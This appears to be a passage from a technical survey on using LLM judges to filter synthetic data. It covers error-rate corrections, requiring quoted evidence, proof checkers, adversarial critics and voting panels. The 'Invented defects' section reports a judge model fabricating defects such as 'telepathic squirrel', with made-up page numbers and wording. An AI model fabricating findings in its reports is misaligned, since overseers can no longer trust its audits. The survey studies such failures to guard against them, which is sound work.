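| TPR 96%, TNR 90% | 0.86 | 0.66 | About 600 labels |

The weak judge's verdicts on the entire dataset are therefore worth about 18 extra human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests a similar standard based on simulations, in which a judge is worth using for this purpose when ρ² is at least 0.4 and is too poor below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also found that high agreement with people does not make it safe to run significance tests on a judge's raw scores. For many measures of agreement between numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

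To get more out of few human labels, Shen and colleagues estimate g, the TPR and the TNR together, but restrict the two rates to ranges that the labels make plausible. On toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods. Estimating the rates separately for documents grouped by the judge's confidence brought the reduction to about 30%, roughly what 40% more human labels would achieve. But if the ranges exclude the true rates, the estimate will be biased no matter how many verdicts the judge adds. When bad documents are rare, a wrong range for the TPR harms the estimate most.

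### Error rates that change with the generator

All of these corrections are more practical if a developer can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for the next generator. Jain and colleagues' regression depends on the error rates carrying over in this way. Fourteen models had judged one another's comments on student programs, which gave 196 pass rates. The regression estimates the 14 good shares (one per generator) and 28 error rates (two per judge) that best fit the equation for P across all 196 cases.

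Pass rates alone can't determine each generator's share of good data, because different combinations of good shares and judge error rates fit them equally well. For example, adding two points to every generator's good share leaves the pass rates unchanged if each judge's error rates shift to compensate. The regression was off by up to 15.8 percentage points without any human labels, but labels for five generators gave an error of 1.2 points for the sixth.

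This figure is the average of six errors, one for each generator left out in turn. Jain and colleagues call it a maximum error, but each maximum was taken over a single generator. The generators also had similar good shares, with five between 92.8% and 95.4% and one at 86.5%. Guessing the average of the five labelled generators, without using any judges, would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halved that error, and it needed human labels for thousands of comments to do so.

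The regression assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR stay the same from one generator to the next, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they may vary with the generator and the type of error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that when Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had nearly the same J for both models, 0.67 and 0.64.

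Reusing error rates can therefore make a comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. In one of Fiedler's tests, the corrected figures put the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each generator first and sharing error rates only if the difference is small and its interval includes zero. Even then, a small sample may fail to detect a real difference. In the mathematics test, Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, but the interval for the difference included zero.

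## Trials of showing the judge the source and demanding evidence

A developer who finds that a judge is approving low-quality data can show it the source and require evidence for each verdict. In trials published in 2026, showing the source usually made judges much more accurate. Requiring evidence helped less reliably, partly because a judge can quote a real sentence that does not support its verdict.

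### Checking quotations with a program

Forced evidence is a protocol with four steps:

1. The developer splits the rubric into single checks, such as "The answer names the right person."
2. For each check, the judge returns a verdict and an exact quotation or line number from the source.
3. A program searches the source for the quotation.
4. If the search fails, the program changes a pass to "unknown", and the document does not count as approved.

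The German-law question about possession shows how this works. In translation, the statute says that possession passes to the heir. Suppose the judge passes the flawed answer "Possession passes to the heir once the heir has the keys":

| Check | Judge's verdict | Judge's quotation | In the statute? | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right person | Pass | "passes to the heir" | Yes | Pass |
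| Names the right moment | Pass | "on receipt of the keys" | No | Unknown |

The program withholds approval because of the unknown check. But if the judge had quoted "passes to the heir" both times, the program would have found both quotations and approved the answer.

A person or a program must therefore also check that the quotation supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which studies quotations in clinical answers, uses another LLM judge for this check. That judge must decide, using only the quotation as evidence, whether the claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds a new one. The condition about the keys would be an added point.

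The benefit of the protocol depends on how many of the judge's passes survive the check. If s is that share, then

new TPR = TPR × s(good documents)

new false-pass rate = (1 − TNR) × s(bad documents)

A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% has a J of 0.21. If a check for supporting quotations upholds 95% of its passes on good documents but only 40% on bad ones, J rises to 0.61. If the check upholds 95% in both groups, J falls slightly, to 0.20. The check helps only if bad documents are harder to support with quotations than good ones.

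The search also has to tolerate small differences in the text. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test based on professional codes of ethics, the judge quoted a fragment of the answer for each of 1,343 violations. An exact search found only 62% of the fragments. The judge had left formatting symbols out of another 288 and had shortened or reordered 133. The remaining 85 (6%) did not occur in the answer at all. If a document needed five quotations and an exact search had a 62% chance of finding each one, it would find all five only 9% of the time.

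Separate checks also require more model calls. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking several rubric items in one call saves effort but reduces accuracy somewhat.

A pipeline can also give weak evidence less weight instead of making an all-or-nothing decision. The judge that Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, use to choose between candidate solutions gives each check a probability of "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown". The judgment then has the weight

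w = g × (1 − u) × (1 − H ÷ log 3)

where g is 1 if the judgment rests on the available evidence and 0 if it does not, u is the probability of "unknown", and H is the entropy of the three probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. With probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, a supported judgment has a weight of 0.38 and an unsupported one has a weight of zero.

### The same judges with and without the source

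*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), by Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho, is the most detailed trial of showing judges the source. They used seven public datasets, covering tasks such as answering questions, summarising news, translating and following instructions. The same judge assessed the same answers with and without the material that the answers had to respect. They used one of the datasets, on arithmetic, only in experiments where a model revised its answers.

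The clearest results come from Kumar and colleagues, who tested three judges on 1,100 human-labeled claims, half of them supported by a source document. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the TNR) was between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the document, it was between 0.775 and 0.795. Equivalently, J rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.55–0.59.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 43% of the supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Its balanced accuracies imply that the share of unsupported claims it caught also rose, from about 58% to 74%.

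A more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source. On answers with errors marked by human annotators, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the source had an F1 score of 0.336, while Claude Opus 4.8 without the source had 0.217, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged text that is wrong.

Showing the judge the source did not always help. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use so much text. On translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors that judges found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower when they had the source sentence.

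The judge also needs the right source. Gemini raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 20.9 with a document that belonged to a different question, and 7.5 with the true source. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the true source lowered the share of errors found by only 5 points. An incomplete source can cause false passes too, as Shah and colleagues found with their record of replaced documents.

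### How much of the source a judge needs

Kumar and colleagues also varied how they presented the source, using 166 answers, of which 33 were free of errors:

| What the judge received | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The three sentences nearest each claim (11% of the source) | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Numbered sentences, with a citation required for each defect | 92.2% | 2.88 |

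With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its full-source recall, which is the share of errors found. This is not strong support for short extracts, because recall was still 87.0%, or 94% of the full figure, when the judge saw the source without those sentences. The difference is clearer in the false alarms, which nearly tripled when the relevant sentences were missing.

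Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each defect reduced false alarms by 14%, from about 111 to 95 across the 33 error-free answers. The judge did not have to cite evidence for passes, so the test measured protection against wrongful rejections. The requirement did not reduce false passes, since the judge found slightly fewer errors than before. Numbering the sentences may also have contributed to the drop in false alarms. This test and the 11% test were each run once, and a small language model matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors.

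Both tests also missed the targets that Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. The researchers had recorded 83 predictions and tested 81. Only 32 met their targets, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The predictions have no independent timestamp, but selective reporting is less likely because the researchers reported so many failures. The broad contrast between judges with and without the source held up much better than their theory's numerical predictions.

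### Restatements and reference answers

Asking a judge to restate the source before grading, to encourage careful reading, lowered balanced accuracy on summaries of long documents from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most restatements were faithful. Restating the rubric instead lowered it to about 0.645, so the extra writing itself may have contributed to the drop. On short factual questions, restating the source made almost no difference.

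A reference answer can help or harm, depending on how many answers are acceptable:

| What the judge saw besides the text | Balanced accuracy, news summaries | Balanced accuracy, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Correct reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

Good summaries of the same news article can include different facts. With only the article, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. Adding a reference summary raised this to 70%, probably because the judge treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported. Each factual question, however, had one correct answer, so a match with the reference was good evidence that an answer was correct. Some of the gain from using the reference on these questions is trivial, since a correct answer repeats it, but the judge also caught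 slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

For synthetic data, this favours giving the judge the statute or article that the generator used. A model answer is a good substitute only when the question has a single correct answer.

### Revision on a judge's feedback

Pipelines that return a rejected document with the judge's reasons depend on those reasons being right. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers after different kinds of feedback. A program checked instruction-following and arithmetic against fixed rules or an answer key. It compared answers to factual questions with the correct ones, sometimes with the help of a small language model.

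| Feedback | Instruction requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| From a program that knew the correct result | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Here "source" means what the answer had to satisfy, such as the instructions or the arithmetic problem. On the instruction task, feedback from a judge that had not seen the source led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that they had already met. When simply told to revise, the models fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback from the same judge, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

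Most real pipelines don't hide the whole instruction from the judge. But the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points when the judge saw the user's request without its requirements on length, format and wording. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved results on all three tasks when the model saw the source, but left them worse than at the start when it didn't. So a developer who lacks the source should discard rejected documents instead of sending them back with the judge's feedback.

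### Programs that withdraw unsupported verdicts

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, describe a fact-checker whose program can overrule its judge. The judge, a small open model, labels a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough information. It also marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim. The program replaces a verdict with "not enough information" if it breaks any of four rules:

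- **Matching passage:** A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Coverage:** A "supported" verdict needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- **Conflict:** The verdict must be "conflicting" if the marked passages point in both directions, and only then.
- **Attribution:** If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call must confirm that the passages establish who said what and when.

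One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to prosperity. In its reasoning, the judge correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the relevant passage as refuting it, but its verdict was "supported". The program detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. In all five cases of this kind, taking the verdict from the passage marks would have given the correct label.

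On 293 claims, with evidence that was easy to find, the program withdrew 24 verdicts:

| Rule | Verdicts withdrawn | Had been right | Had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 24 | 10 | 14 |

The rules lowered the number of correct final verdicts from 220 to 215. On the 100 claims taken from real fact-checks, it fell from 71 to 65. The attribution rule, which sometimes applied to the wrong claims, caused most of the decline. For example, it applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misclassified "states" as a verb.

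The results look better for a data filter than for a fact-checker, because a filter benefits whenever it withdraws approval from a bad document, while a fact-checker gets credit for withdrawing a wrong verdict only if "not enough information" is the correct answer. The rules did pick out the less reliable verdicts, since 58% of those withdrawn had been wrong, compared with 25% of all outcomes before the rules were applied.

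When ten models assessed identical passages without the attribution rule, the other rules withdrew 114 verdicts, half of them correct. Depending on the model, the net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15. The largest loss occurred because one model often reported low coverage for claims it had correctly called supported.

These rules rely on the judge's own marks. In a second experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) required quotations. Models proposed quotations for and against each claim, a program confirmed that the quotations existed, and another model stated what each one established without being told which side had proposed it. The program then derived a verdict from the quotations that passed these checks, or gave no verdict.

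The researchers compared this procedure with a plain judge on 300 claims, giving both the same passages. With the same small model in every role, the procedure reached 166 definite verdicts, of which 78% were correct. The plain judge reached 203, of which 75% were correct. Quotations therefore raised the accuracy of definite verdicts by only three percentage points and led to 23 fewer correct ones.

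The procedure was more useful for correcting the judge's verdicts. When its verdict replaced the judge's wherever it gave one, the number of correct answers rose from 186 to 195. Taking the majority of five verdicts from the judge gave 196 at a similar cost, so the gain is not clear evidence that quotations in particular help.

The researchers also removed the relevant passages, leaving only passages written for other claims. The judges and the quotation procedures still reached definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Each of these verdicts from the quotation procedures rested on a quotation that the program had confirmed. Some passages may have been relevant by chance, but the result shows why finding a quotation is not enough to trust the verdict. Judges may also ignore good evidence. Xu found that judges ruled against counterevidence they had listed themselves.

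### Evidence from a proof checker

Mathematics allows stronger evidence than a quotation. In Lean, a system for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. That statement may not match what its author meant, so LLM judges can compare it with the original in ordinary language.

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Lean could help an LLM judge. Its tool searched for counterexamples and for contradictory or unnecessary assumptions. On 1,527 labelled statements, the judge's accuracy was 0.845 without this evidence and 0.840 with it.

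The tool's evidence was usually right, but the tool rarely found any. It found a counterexample or contradictory assumptions in 47 statements, 45 of which were labeled unfaithful. But all its evidence together exposed only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the other unfaithful statements were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the original, which Lean cannot detect. The judge had also already flagged 40 of the 47.

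Letting the evidence overrule the judge worked slightly better than adding it to the prompt. It changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better, for an accuracy of 0.847. The other two statements had been labelled faithful, but both are false for n = 0, so the evidence may have exposed a fault that the labels don't reflect.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, reduced false passes much more by accepting a statement only if it passed several checks. One model translated the Lean statement back into English, and another compared the result with the original. Where possible, a program also tested formulas at sample points. A further check looked for empty statements, including those whose contradictory assumptions would prove anything. The counts in the paper give these rates:

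| Statements | Method | TPR | TNR | J | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | GPT-5.5 alone | 82% | 90% | 0.73 | 15.7% |
| Special functions | All checks | 55% | 98% | 0.53 | 4.8% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | GPT-5.5 alone | 92% | 87% | 0.79 | 14.8% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | All checks | 85% | 93% | 0.78 | 9.2% |

J did not improve, and on special functions the stricter method rejected 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. But it accepted 5 wrong statements instead of 28. A developer who can easily generate more statements would probably prefer the stricter method. The comparison does not show how much of the effect came from the mechanical checks, because the stricter method also included the extra LLM check.

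### Invented defects

A judge that has to report defects may make them up. In September 2026, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, reported an extreme case. They had planted three defects in each of 150 academic papers: a spelling mistake, a word that reversed a claim, and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the defects in 60 of the papers:

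| Test | Papers | Planted defects | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batches, of 7 and 3 papers | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Large-scale test, six batches of 8 papers | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the large-scale test, the model reported defects such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which did not appear in any of the papers. It gave page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons for them. These reports had the same format as real findings.

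Batch size may not be the cause, because the large-scale test used batches of eight papers and the model found 71% of the defects in a batch of seven. The researchers gave the model web addresses instead of the papers' text, so it may have failed to open the papers and guessed what they contained. They tested only one model and ran each test once.

Parekh and colleagues recommend searching the document for every reported defect. This would have removed the invented phrases, but it would not have recovered the 140 planted defects the model missed. If a pipeline deletes invented findings and then approves every document with no findings left, it will approve defective documents. It should mark those with no findings left "unknown" and check them again, preferably one at a time with the text in the prompt.

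A text search cannot remove a false complaint that quotes a real sentence. In one of the single-paper tests, the model missed all three planted defects and reported six others, and nobody checked whether those six were real. When Kumar and colleagues tested judges without a source, the judges wrongly flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers.

### Qualities that a quotation cannot prove

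Requiring the judge to quote evidence works best when a short passage can settle the question, such as whether a document gives the right deadline from a statute, dose from a medical guideline or figure from a report. It can also reveal an omission if the judge quotes an exception that the document left out. The source has to be complete enough to settle the question, and the pipeline has to work even if some good documents are discarded.

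The evidence is weaker for general writing quality. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a scoring system that turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, asks for evidence from the text and adjusts the scores to match human ones. They then removed the evidence requirement and measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Task | With evidence | Without evidence |
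|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Agreement fell on all four tasks, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. Judging by the reported standard errors, chance could explain the drop on any single task. The researchers also say that qualities that are only implicit in the text or depend on the whole of it need better kinds of evidence.

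A judge can quote a clumsy sentence, but people may disagree about whether it is clumsy, and no single quotation shows that an essay is well organised. Originality is even harder to show by quotation, because a quotation can prove that a story contains a stock phrase, but not that other stories in the dataset share its plot.

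## Trials of adversarial critics and panels

When quoted evidence is unavailable or settles little, a developer can make the judging more hostile or use more than one judge. People use similar names for five different set-ups:

| Set-up | How it works |
|---|---|
| Stricter instruction | The usual judge has orders to reject when in doubt |
| Adversarial critic | A model has orders to find reasons to reject |
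| Narrow critics | Several models each look for one kind of defect |
| Panel | Several judges each give a verdict, and a vote decides |
| Second-stage auditor | A second model checks the first one's findings |

### Stricter instructions and adversarial critics

Giving a judge a stricter instruction takes less compute than adding a critic or a panel. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this on ten judges that read images as well as text, using answers that came with persuasive explanations. Telling the judges to decide conservatively raised the share of wrong answers they rejected by a quarter on average. The share rose by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B but fell by 1.0 for InternVL3.5-8B. Asking the judges to answer the question themselves before judging raised rejections by 13%.

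More detailed instructions may add little once the judge has the evidence. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 single errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check, in records of AI agents working with patient files. Six judges assessed the faulty records and the correct originals. The table gives Youden's J, counting a flag as a rejection:

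| What the judges saw | Instruction | J, error left the final answer unchanged | J, error changed the final answer | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Overall verdict | −0.01 | 0.01 | 56% |
| Answer and actions | Overall verdict | 0.49 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Full record | Overall verdict | 0.80 | 0.69 | 8% |
| Full record | Check each step | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |
| Full record | Safety checklist | 0.83 | 0.65 | 6% |

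The evidence raised J from about zero to 0.69 or more, while the choice of instruction changed it by at most 0.10 when the full record was provided. Jiang and colleagues found that explicit integrity checks sometimes raised acceptance by LLM reviewers.

A critic assigned an adversarial role may still agree too easily. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics in every pairing of models endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to correct ones. Critics that were right had nearly always worked through the problem themselves, while those that endorsed a wrong answer had usually adopted its framing without checking it. A critic should therefore probably solve the problem before it sees the answer.

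*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an extreme case from software security. More than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a reported flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, even though some had been told to refute it. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Critics can also make the opposite error and invent defects, as the model with the "telepathic squirrel" did.

### Why a majority vote can make things worse

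Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each passes a bad document with probability q. The chance that at least two of them pass it is

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

and the chance that all three pass it is q³. For judges with a TNR of 25%, q is 75%, so a majority passes 84% of bad documents. If any one judge can veto a document, only 42% get through. The same formulas give the results for good documents, which each judge passes 96% of the time. The last column starts from 1,000 documents, 200 of them bad:

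| Rule | Good passed | Bad passed | J | Bad share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 96% | 75% | 0.21 | 16.3% |
| Majority of three | 99.5% | 84% | 0.15 | 17.5% |
| Veto by any of three | 88% | 42% | 0.46 | 10.7% |

A majority vote amplifies the judges' usual verdict. These judges usually pass both good and bad documents, so voting makes both even more likely to pass. Voting reduces false passes only if the judges already reject more than half of the bad documents.

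*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) reports a case that meets this condition. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, looked for planted faults in mathematical models written by LLMs. A single run caught 91.7% of the faulty models and wrongly flagged 20.0% of the correct ones. A vote over five runs caught 93.2% and wrongly flagged 11.7%. Five independent judges with the same error rates as the single run would have caught over 99% and wrongly flagged about 6%, so the runs shared many errors.

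### A panel of 14 judges

Most of the 14 validators that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback had true negative rates (TNRs) below 25%. As expected, a majority vote also did badly, with a TNR of 19.2%. They then tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 validators call it invalid. This raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a true positive rate (TPR) of 95.5%.

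They also report that all 14 judges accepted about 58% of the valid comments and missed 26% or 29% of the invalid ones. These figures show roughly what a veto by any single judge would have done:

| Votes needed to reject | TPR | TNR | J | Invalid share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 58% | 71–74% | About 0.3 | 3.5–3.9% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 30.9% | 0.26 | 5.6% |
| 7 (no majority for "valid") | Not reported | 19.2% | – | – |

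Before filtering, 453 comments (7.6%) were invalid. The four-vote veto removes about 140 of them and 250 valid comments. The one-vote veto would remove more than 320 invalid comments, but also about 2,300 valid ones.

If 14 judges, each with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, made independent errors, the four-vote veto would have a TNR of 48% and reject almost no valid comments. A majority vote would have a TNR of only 4%. Shared errors therefore made the veto less effective, and the majority vote less harmful, than they would have been with independent errors.

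Jain and colleagues report a maximum error of 2.8% for the four-vote veto, compared with 4.8% for the majority vote. This is the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments from any one generator, not the share of wrong verdicts. The veto's estimate is accurate partly because its two kinds of mistake offset each other. It wrongly rejects about 250 comments and wrongly passes about 310, so it estimates the overall share of valid comments at 93.5%, compared with a true share of 92.4%. This helps a developer who only wants to count bad documents much more than one who wants to remove them.

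Choosing the threshold also requires labelled data. Four votes worked best on the comments the experts had labelled, but a panel with stricter judges would need a different number. The researchers chose and assessed the threshold on the same six generators, so the 2.8% may be optimistic.

About 9.7% of the validators' verdicts were unusable, mostly because of formatting errors, and were treated as missing. The majority rule required eight votes for "valid", so a missing verdict counted against the comment. The rule's maximum error was 14.8% until the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts. The veto's results hardly changed, because a missing verdict doesn't count as a veto.

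A similar rule was the best of four ways to reach a final label for parts of legal answers in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025). Any of three judges could mark a part as incorrect, and a majority vote decided the other labels.

### Shared errors

Shared errors weaken a veto. Suppose half of the bad documents get past every judge, and each judge has an independent 50% chance of catching any of the others. Each judge then passes 75% of the bad documents. If any of three judges can veto a document, 56% of the bad ones still pass, compared with 42% if the judges' errors were fully independent. Adding more judges can't bring this below 50%, and each one rejects more good documents. If the judges wrongly reject good documents independently of one another, J is highest with three judges, at 0.32, and falls to 0.16 with ten.

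The judges' errors on bad documents in this example have a correlation of 0.33, which is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between k judges into a number of effective votes:

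effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges could raise that to at most 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

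Choosing the best judge from each of the seven families did not help, since together those judges were worth only 1.9 votes. Some items were ambiguous, so the judges may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority view. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli's tasks all had a few fixed answers, and the correlation between judges may be different for open-ended text.

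*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found even closer agreement on confident mistakes. Jev, a grading model that returns probabilities without text, had made 84 errors with especially high confidence. In runs from September 2026, three LLM judges graded the same items, and 96.0% of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Juries that pooled the judges' verdicts were never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Most of the shared errors were scores that were too low, so a veto would have made this problem worse.

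Some errors overlap less. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examined verdicts that changed after a rewording that should have made no difference. For every pair of judges, the items with changed verdicts overlapped by less than 20%. Voting could remove much of this instability, though it cannot correct a mistake most judges share. Li and colleagues also found that panels were better than a single model at spotting low-quality text.

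### Extra roles and larger models

A developer could pay for a larger model instead of a panel. Pavlíček and colleagues included both options in their November 2026 study of 300 claims. The multi-role procedure in the table is their quotation procedure, and its auditor is the model that decides what each quotation establishes.

| Set-up | Correct verdicts of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
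| Judge with 9 billion parameters | 186 | 3,754 |
| Judge with 27 billion parameters, same family | 156 | 3,824 |
| Judge with 31 billion parameters, another family | 157 | 3,909 |
| Vote over five runs of the smallest judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Multi-role procedure alone, six versions | 153–164 | 16,510–17,876 |
| Smallest judge, corrected by the procedure | 195 | About 21,000 |

The larger judges did worse mainly because they were more cautious. The 27-billion-parameter judge answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smallest judge, but 81% of its definite verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of the smallest judge's. A data filter might benefit from this caution. The researchers also developed the judge's prompt with the smallest model and turned off reasoning for all the models, so the result is weak evidence against larger models in general.

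The choice of auditor mattered much more than the choice of models proposing the quotations. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the errors more independent. The two larger judges, which came from different families, had more similar errors than the two judges from the same family, and when both larger judges were wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims. The correction helped most when it paired a cautious judge with a more decisive auditor, so developers should compare candidates' errors instead of relying on who made them.

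### Narrow critics

A narrow critic has a single task, such as finding wrong dates or circular arguments. A pipeline can combine several critics and let any one of them reject a document. Because they look for different things, they may be less likely to all miss the same flaw than a panel of judges with identical prompts.

One blogger who drafts essays with an LLM tested this approach on writing style. A single LLM judge picked the best of five rewrites of a paragraph, which the blogger thought was worse than the original. In a blind comparison of human text with model rewrites, the blogger preferred the human text in 90% of cases and the LLM judge preferred it in 5%. They disagreed on at least 85% of the pairs, so reversing the judge's choices would have matched the blogger's taste far better. Picking the lowest-scoring of many drafts might not work, though, because that draft could be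 bad for other reasons.

The blogger then replaced the judge with a set of critics, each looking for one kind of flawed thinking, and a program that counted typical signs of AI writing. A model revised each paragraph over several rounds to satisfy both. On 40 new paragraphs, the blogger clearly preferred the results to a frontier model's single-attempt rewrites and preferred them to the human originals about half the time.

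The samples were small, and the only rater had built the system and recognised some of the human paragraphs. With 40 comparisons, an even split is compatible with a true preference rate from 35% to 65%. The test also cannot separate the critics' effect from the effects of the style program and repeated revision. It measured how well the critics guided revision, so they may do better or worse as a filter.

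Larger studies support combining LLMs with mechanical checks, whose mistakes are likely to differ from an LLM's. Mei and Douglas used a program to test formulas at sample points. In one dataset, it flagged 41 statements that had been labeled correct, and expert review found real defects in all 41. An LLM that compared meanings had missed many of the defects that the program found. In Ghafouri's study, LLM judges and a rule-based checker with access to the patient records together caught 97% of the planted errors. But Ghafouri had used a rule-based checker to select the correct records, so the test is weak evidence of how often such a checker raises false alarms.

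Narrow critics can miss faults that depend on the whole document. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) had judges assess research agents' work either piece by piece or as a whole. Piecewise judging was better for finding local faults such as missing evidence, but worse for noticing that a response had drifted off topic. A set of narrow critics should therefore be joined by at least one that reads the entire document and checks whether it serves its overall purpose.

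### Auditing the first judge's findings

A second-stage auditor usually reviews the defects the first model reports and discards those it considers false. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), one model looked for the first mistake in records of AI agents operating a phone, and a second pass by the same model checked each finding. The share of findings that were real rose from 87.2% to 90.8%. The share of mistakes found stayed at about 52%, because the second pass did not look for mistakes the first had missed.

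*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) found the same pattern in a security-testing agent. The median share of reported flaws that were real was 47% with an auditing stage and 35% without it. The share of known flaws that the agent found did not change significantly. A model judged which flaws were real, and a planned human check had not yet been done.

An auditor used this way in a data filter recovers good documents that the judge wrongly rejected. To reduce false passes, it has to review the documents that passed, which takes far more work. If the judge passes 93% of a dataset, the auditor rereads 7% of the documents to check the rejections and 93% to check the passes. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes the same trade-off in labelling text. Reviewing only the passages that the first model had marked saved 85% of the second model's calls, but it misses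 errors among the unmarked passages.

### The cost of rejecting too much

A strict filter removes more good documents than bad ones when bad documents are rare. If 75 of 1,000 documents are bad, letting any of three independent judges veto a document removes 43 bad documents and 107 good ones. A developer with spare candidates can easily replace 107 ordinary documents. The loss matters more if the judges tend to reject the same kind of good document.

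*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) filtered synthetic examples by requiring every judge to approve. Going from one judge to three cut the number retained from 16,147 to 6,438, while the resulting classifier's accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.1%. But the paper reports accuracy "on the remaining items". If this means the retained examples, accuracy may have risen because the stricter filter left easier ones.

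Judges may also treat unfamiliar material as wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could tell real bibliography entries from invented ones. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real entries from 2021–2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024–2025, which were more likely to be missing from its training data. Models with access to databases still made this mistake because they tended to flag an entry as soon as they found it missing from one database.

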